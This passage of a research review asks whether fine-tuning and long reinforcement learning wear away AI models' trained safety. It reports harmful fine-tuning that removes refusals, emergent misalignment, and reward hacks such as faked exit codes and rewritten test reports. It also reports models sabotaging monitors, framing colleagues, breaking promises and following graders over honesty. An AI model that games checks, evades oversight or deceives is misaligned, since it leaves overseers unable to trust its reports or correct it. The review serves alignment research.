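The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once an answer had begun to comply, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Similarly, when the researchers started base models' responses with a suitable refusal phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma.

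Their explanation involves both the data and the training method. People who write SFT examples don't start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a similar explanation, based on language models' tendency to continue whatever they have started. Because of this tendency, training can change a response by changing only its opening.

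This would explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. When the team trained Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. The explanation also suggests a remedy, which the team tested by training a model on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This extended the model's safety behaviour further into the response and often made it more robust. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

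Tian and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmful data had also damaged its ability to continue a refusal once it had begun, an effect that the first few tokens don't fully explain. They tested the fine-tuned model on 110 harmful requests where it still had a substantial chance of opening with a refusal. In 83 cases, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. This happened even in 22 of the 32 cases where the probability of an initial refusal was above 0.9.

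Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, studied which parts of a network produce safe behaviour. They hypothesise that safety training teaches a model that could fulfil a harmful request to choose whether to fulfil or refuse it, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Such a simple choice should need few of the model's units, so they removed units and measured whether safety or usefulness suffered. Only 1.3–1.4% of units served safety exclusively. Others served both safety and usefulness, and at least 20% seemed to serve neither.

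Fine-tuning for a new task tends to repurpose units involved in safety, which would explain why harmless data can weaken refusals. When Li and Kim froze 7.5% of the model's components, including the units that served only safety, the model kept most of its safety behaviour while learning the new task. Several methods that train only a small number of weights preserved safety less well, so freezing the right components seems to matter more than limiting how many change.

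Training that involves only a small number of units can still affect more than the surface of the network. Li and Kim compared a model's internal state after a harmful request alone with its state when the request was followed by the start of a refusal or of a compliant answer. In safety-trained models, the first state was closer to the refusal state, even in the early layers. "Superficial" therefore describes how simple the choice between refusing and complying is, not where in the network it happens.

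Another explanation is that a model may come to treat a style it has often seen in harmless requests as a sign that a request is harmless. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 2,134 harmful requests, with and without the words that asked for a particular form of answer. Thirty-two of the models were less safe when those words were present. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the wording of requests that got past the safety training appeared more often in the instruction data.

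To test this, the team fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 harmless examples in different styles. The model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the style it had trained on, and the effect grew with the proportion of examples in that style. Adding a small amount of safety data in the same style prevented most of the damage. Matching the style mattered more than the amount of safety data.

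### Broad misconduct from a narrow fault

Removing refusals makes a model comply with users who ask for something harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody asks it to. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. As Marks and colleagues noted, the effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

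In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions that might draw out bad conduct, and counted an answer as bad only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

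GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, and slightly more so when the errors were subtle. Training on correct answers did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject was not enough to cause it. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice but did not appear until 75% for code. In work the paper describes, Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model whose answers were coherent 99% of the time.

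Emergent misalignment is more than a loss of safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning must have introduced or strengthened a tendency that the model hadn't generally shown before.

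Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of change in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A reward carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Earlier safety training reduced the effect with reinforcement learning, but not with SFT. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when the model writes the responses it is trained on.

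Their main explanation, that fine-tuning strengthens misaligned personas learned in pretraining, fits the persona selection model. Amplifying the GPT-4o feature for morally questionable characters made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and strengthening just one raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

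Later work suggests that the change is less simple than flipping a single switch. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models prompted to play an evil persona follow a different pattern from fine-tuned ones. It also cites other researchers' explanation that broad misalignment can be easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activations before fine-tuning to partly predict its scores on individual questions afterwards. Earlier training therefore still affected how the model misbehaved.

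Reversing the misalignment took far less data than causing it. After Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%. But on a broader test, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels, and the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The team doesn't claim that other kinds of misalignment would be as easy to reverse.

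### What this implies about compute share

Supporters of both the small-data view and the dominant-optimisation view can cite these results. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues overrode safety training with a hundred examples, which is at most 0.01% of the number used in the original training if that training used a million or more. This is evidence against any rule that the larger of two stages must have more influence. But if a hundred examples can remove a value, the original training may not have instilled it deeply, and a long reinforcement learning stage might remove it too.

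The removal of safety training by brief fine-tuning could also reflect the influence of pretraining, the largest stage. If models are elastic, as Ji and colleagues propose, and tend to return towards their pretrained state, hostile fine-tuning would only have to let that happen. Base and post-trained models score similarly in TamperBench, which fits this account. Emergent misalignment fits it less well, because a model with no safety training to lose also became malicious. Pretraining may have supplied the malicious character, but it had supplied many others too, and fine-tuning on 6,000 examples determined which one appeared.

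The evidence can be read in three ways, with different consequences for long reinforcement learning. One is that the last stage determines behaviour, because each update starts from the current weights and nothing requires it to preserve earlier behaviour. This fits how quickly models lost their refusals and how quickly the misaligned model recovered. But it holds at most for the last stage that bears directly on a behaviour. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the benefits of training on documents about well-behaved AIs survived SFT and DPO, which did little to oppose them.

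Brief fine-tuning may also remove safety training because small stages make shallow changes, in which case developers could make values last by giving them a larger share of training. The evidence that refusals depend on the first few tokens and a small set of units shows that the changes were shallow, but not that the small amount of training made them so. Qi and colleagues made safety training deeper by changing what the examples showed. Ji and colleagues found that models with more safety training lost it faster, although their largest set had only 10,000 examples.

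Finally, refusal may be shallower than values, since a model can stop refusing while keeping much of what once led it to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the model's activations at the end of a user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, just before the response. The first mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while the second reflected whether the model would refuse it.

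To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were separate, the team asked models whether requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of a harmless request. Pushing them in the refusal direction generally did not, although it could make the model refuse a harmless request when given the request directly. The team then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed.

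Tian and colleagues got a similar result with three models that, after fine-tuning, complied with 97–98% of harmful requests in one test. Simple probes on the models' activations could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal of harmfulness becomes clearer as a model continues a harmful answer.

But a model can recognise harm without being disposed to avoid it, just as a swindler can recognise fraud. It could learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in pretraining and keep that ability without any tendency to act on it. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the internal representation of refusal very little, even though the models had stopped refusing, so an intact representation doesn't show that the corresponding disposition is intact.

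The chemistry experiment by Minder and colleagues provides stronger support, because it damaged resistance to jailbreaks much more than choices in moral dilemmas. However, the chemistry data did not argue for the opposite values, and emergent misalignment shows that data implying a different character can change much more than refusals.

An experiment could separate these readings by training copies of one base model to refuse harmful requests and to be honest when a lie would be convenient. Some copies would get 1,000 examples of each behaviour, others 10,000 or 100,000. The researchers would then train every copy against both behaviours and count the updates needed to halve how often each one occurs. If later training simply overrides earlier training, the count should hardly depend on the number of original examples. If small stages make shallow changes, the count should rise with that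 number. If refusal is shallower than other values, refusals should disappear well before honesty, however many examples the copy got.

The researchers would also need copies trained on the same number of examples but with different content, such as responses that start badly and recover. If those copies kept the trained behaviour under hostile training for as long as copies trained on ten times as much ordinary data, content would matter more than budget. The researchers could also measure relearning. If a model needed far fewer examples to regain its honesty than a base model needed to learn it, the hostile training would have suppressed the value without erasing it. It would be hard to make the opposing data equally strong for refusal and honesty, because an example of compliance directly contradicts refusal, while honesty can fail in many ways.

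## Whether long reinforcement learning on tasks erodes trained character

Hostile fine-tuning trains a model directly against a value, but RLVR usually doesn't. A unit test checks whether code works, and its result doesn't depend on whether the model was patient with the user or candid about its mistakes. On the small-data view, character trained in a small stage should survive even a very long RLVR run, provided the tasks don't reward some other character. On the dominant-optimisation view, a long enough run should weaken that character, and longer runs should weaken it more.

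The theory of reinforcement learning supports part of each prediction. Traits that don't affect the reward tend to keep whatever advantage they start with, while traits that reduce it tend to disappear if training continues long enough.

### Traits that make no difference to the reward

If a model can respond in only two ways and both earn the same reward, reinforcement learning leaves their probabilities unchanged on average. This is no longer true once the model can also fail. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analysed a toy model with three possible actions. Each action *i* has a score θ_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to e^θ_i. Training changes the scores on average by

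change in θ_i ∝ p_i × (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the action's reward and r̄ is the average reward the model currently earns.

Suppose the model solves a problem carefully 20% of the time, solves it carelessly 10% of the time and fails the other 70%. Both kinds of solution earn 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward, r̄, is 0.3. The score for careful solutions rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 units and the score for careless ones by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Careful solutions gain twice as much for the same reward because the model produces them twice as often, so their lead is larger at the next update.

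Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that this always happens in such a model. If actions *a* and *b* both earn the highest available reward r*, then

rate of change of log(p_a / p_b) ∝ (p_a − p_b) × (r* − r̄)

so whichever is ahead at the start pulls further ahead. The last factor shrinks towards zero as the model stops failing. A longer run on problems the model has already mastered therefore adds little to the lead.

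A small training stage could determine the effect of a much larger one. If a few thousand examples of character training make careful work more common at the start of RLVR, RLVR may then amplify it. It could also amplify unwanted habits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites work by Khalifa and colleagues in which reinforcement learning amplified reward hacking (passing the check without doing the task) that models had learned in earlier fine-tuning.

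Real training may amplify an early lead less than the toy model does. With a KL penalty, the theoretical optimum multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as it was after the earlier stage. Chance also affects the result, because each update uses only a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with the two successful actions equally likely could end up strongly favouring either one, especially with small batches and large updates. Geodesic warns that none of this proves language models behave the same way.

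The argument applies to motives as well as actions. Suppose a model sometimes completes tasks because it wants to help and sometimes because it wants a high score, and does equally well either way. Geodesic simulated three runs that started with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned motive. All three performed identically throughout training, but on tasks unlike those in training, only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well.

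Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect in an actual language model, the billion-parameter Gemma 3 1B. They labelled multiple-choice questions either A or B and invented two characters. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the opposite. After SFT on 1,500 transcripts, the model responded as each character about half the time. The team then applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts labelled A, rewarding only correct answers, and the model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% it had scored before SFT. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the two sets of questions differed only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on B questions made the model respond as Bob instead.

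The reward in this experiment was unrelated to refusing B questions. The model learned to refuse them because 1,500 transcripts had linked that refusal to the character who did well on A questions. In another version, the team labelled tasks with years, and further training on each year's tasks left the model underperforming on tasks from later years. The set-up is deliberately artificial, with characters who announce their names. But the basic pattern doesn't depend on one small network, since it also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

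### Traits that cost reward

Barzdukas and colleagues also proved a result that favours the dominant-optimisation view. In the same idealised model, every behaviour that earns less than the highest available reward eventually disappears, however common it was at the start.

Geodesic applied this to reward hacking. Suppose honest attempts at a coding task succeed 80% of the time and a hack always works. If the model starts with 20% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 79% failures, its average reward is 0.17. The score for honest attempts then rises by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.17) = 0.126 units, and the score for hacking rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.17), or about 0.008 units. The model therefore first learns to work honestly.

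Now suppose training has continued until the model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and hacks the other 1%. The average reward is now 0.802, slightly more than an honest attempt earns, so each update lowers the honest score by about 0.002 and raises the hacking score by the same amount. From here on, training makes hacking more likely, and in the idealised model hacking always replaces honest attempts eventually. The developer would therefore have an honest model only if they stopped the run early, even though the data and reward stayed the same throughout.

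Good initial values delay this, but not reliably. When Geodesic simulated updates based on limited numbers of attempts, some runs from apparently safe starting points sampled the hack early by chance and went on to learn it.

The toy model assumes that honest attempts never succeed more than 80% of the time, but a real model gets better at the task during RLVR, which narrows the advantage of hacking. If honest attempts always succeeded, they would earn the same reward as hacking, and honesty would keep its early lead. Hard problems and faulty tests are therefore a bigger threat to honesty than long training on problems that the model can solve.

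A developer may not notice that a check is rewarding the wrong thing. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the full record of an RLVR run does not help detect wrong answers that the check accepts. The paper proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust training.

### What reward hacking teaches

A small loss of honesty in coding tasks would matter less if it stayed there. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether it spreads. They taught a pretrained model about several hacks, through either synthetic documents or its prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. One hack ended the program early with an exit code that signals success. Another made every comparison between the program's output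 and the right answer return true, and a third rewrote the test report.

The model learned to hack, and then also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing a coding check, such as whether it would disrupt a system that monitored it or frame a colleague. The synthetic documents alone had not raised the rate of misbehaviour. Later safety training with ordinary chat prompts only partly reduced the misbehaviour. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude Sonnet 4.

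MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment by telling the model, in its training prompts, that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to hack under this method, which is called inoculation prompting.

The persona arithmetic could explain this. Suppose a malicious character hacks three times as often as an honest one when hacking is forbidden. Each rewarded hack then triples the odds of the malicious character relative to the honest one. If the prompt permits hacking, both characters hack equally often, so the odds stay the same. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiments, explicitly requesting insecure code prevented the broad damage.

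Because a sentence in the prompt adds almost no compute to training, the two kinds of run used practically the same amount. They also had the same reward, yet they produced models with different values, a difference that no measure of a stage's size could have predicted.

It is less certain how general the result is. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment in 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They compared these models with copies that went through the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled, so this comparison is also at nearly equal compute.

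When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack. Most then disrupted monitors and framed colleagues more often than the comparison models, though the increase was minimal for the largest, gpt-oss-120b. When the models instead learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents, only the Olmo models learned to hack. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo framed a colleague in 65% of tests after one run and 39% after another that differed only in random seed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 25% and 15%. Scores on the other tests were much lower, mostly below 10%.

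The rise over the comparison model was significant for the larger Olmo but less clear for the smaller one, partly because the smaller one's comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. That drift is a small sign that RLVR can affect conduct even without hacking, though it may have been noise.

Inoculation prompting also worked less well. Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings on the smaller Olmo. The model learned to hack under all of them, and it disrupted monitors and framed colleagues most often with the inoculation prompts, although the results were noisy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, likewise describe the method as a partial remedy that can still leave a model with undesirable behaviour.

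The gpt-oss models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training, while the Olmo models had received only a short SFT stage, which might suggest that thorough post-training protects a model. Golechha and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that character training before reinforcement learning could make the damage spread further by strengthening a model's sense of self. Broad misalignment may require a model to move from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and many open models have only a weak sense of who they are. They have not tested this, but an experiment that added character training to the Olmo models would be fairly cheap.

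### Safety before and after RLVR

The hacking experiments deliberately use faulty checks. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary RLVR on maths and code in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They used five sets of harmful requests to compare six RLVR models and two SFT models with the Qwen2.5 models these were trained from.

On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3 percentage points, while SFT on reasoning examples raised it by 25. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety. The table shows the rates on the largest set of 1,000 requests.

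| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
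| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements behind the average come from a maths model that complied with most harmful requests before RLVR, so it had little safe behaviour to lose. The three RLVR runs that started from instruction-tuned models, which refused most harmful requests, all ended slightly worse on this set. The 32-billion-parameter model's increase of 5.8 points is well outside the sampling error. On the four smaller sets, these three runs showed no consistent change. So RLVR did much less damage than SFT, but the claim that it did none is too strong.

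The runs are also a weak test of the dominant-optimisation view, because Cho and colleagues stopped their own runs early and used a KL penalty. They provide little evidence about a run that takes a large share of a frontier model's compute. The comparison with SFT is still useful, and it agrees with *RL's Razor*, where reinforcement learning also changed models less than SFT did.

They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, and each way has a probability *s* of being safe and a probability *g* of earning the reward. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty of strength β, the average safety changes by at most

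|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = e^(g/β)

Here E and Cov are the average and covariance over the starting model's responses. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change, however hard the developer trains. If unsafe responses succeed more often, safety falls.

This agrees with the toy models, where the threat also comes from a conflict between the trait and the reward. But the derivation treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the side effects of shared weights. For example, a maths run never rewards or penalises the response to a request for a weapon, so the formula predicts no change in that response.

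*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists greater susceptibility to jailbreaks among the main threats during or after RLVR. But it describes such costs as neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR, because reasoning-heavy supervised fine-tuning and RLHF show similar patterns.

### A production run at OpenAI

Evidence from a much larger run comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested checkpoints from part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. In alignment tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, even though there were no alignment environments in it.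 In capability tests, the rate stayed at zero.

A broader habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, increased in both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning that goes beyond what the scenario mentions to consider how someone might grade or monitor the model. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

OpenAI had not yet trained a character into the model, so these figures do not measure the erosion of one. A model can also know about a test without behaving badly in it. In a scenario about power-seeking, the rate of misaligned actions started high and showed no significant net change. OpenAI found no sign of a misaligned persona, and on some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, the model gave no misaligned answers. As far as OpenAI could observe, the model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking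 in training, which may be why the broad misalignment did not appear.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, then tested whether the run had made the model care more about what a grader wants. A model that serves its developers and one that serves the grader behave alike whenever the two agree, so the team had to separate them. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on synthetic documents reporting that OpenAI's grader preferred one thing and its leadership the opposite, and fine-tuned another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. For a behaviour *f*, the measure is

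gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when leadership prefers it

so a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. They began with neutral features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the opposing side was the leadership, users or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was pronounced on two of the team's four main tests and mixed on the others.

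The team used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents report that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents report that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

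The late checkpoint was far less honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Reinforcement learning had made its honesty depend more on which behaviour it expected the grader to reward. An ordinary honesty test might not detect this, because a model that recognises the test would pass it.

There may be other explanations, such as a more capable checkpoint absorbing the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other alternatives for the coding-style results and found that none accounted for the trend. The evidence on honesty comes from only two checkpoints, though the late one also showed a much larger gap in a second scenario, about falsifying records.

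Later training changed the model again. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, misaligned actions in the record-falsifying scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a scenario where a high test score would block the model's deployment, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether metagaming had declined in the first scenario or the model had just stopped writing it down.

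A follow-up post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reports a similar pattern in a simpler test. The model receives an instruction to output one number and a hint that the grader rewards a different one. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even after reading that people would review its reasoning, after reasoning its way to the conclusion that the threat was a bluff. In the discussion, one of the researchers considers it an open question how much safety training removed this tendency and how much it only masked it, but is sure that it did not remove it completely.

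The discussion also quotes the OpenAI observation most relevant to erosion. When OpenAI gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, their reasoning about the reward process increased again, as the dominant-optimisation view predicts. But OpenAI had not investigated this in depth, and gave no figures for how much the models' conduct changed or how long the extra training lasted.

### Frontier models in 2026

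Newer models show some of the same signs. Højmark and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, which detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations indicated awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

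This makes it unlikely that o3 was a special case. But it doesn't show that the models' trained character eroded, because a model can think about its grader more often and remain just as honest. To show erosion, researchers would have to test the same values at several points in the run, using methods like the contrasting documents to detect honesty that depends on the reward.

Two other cases cannot count as evidence about compute share without published compute figures for each training stage. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Long reinforcement learning on tasks could have caused the failure, but so could a gap in safety training like the one Kutasov and colleagues found. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published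 a month earlier, describes targeted training that reduced ten alignment failures. This would favour the small-data view if the targeted training was tiny compared with the reinforcement learning that preceded it.
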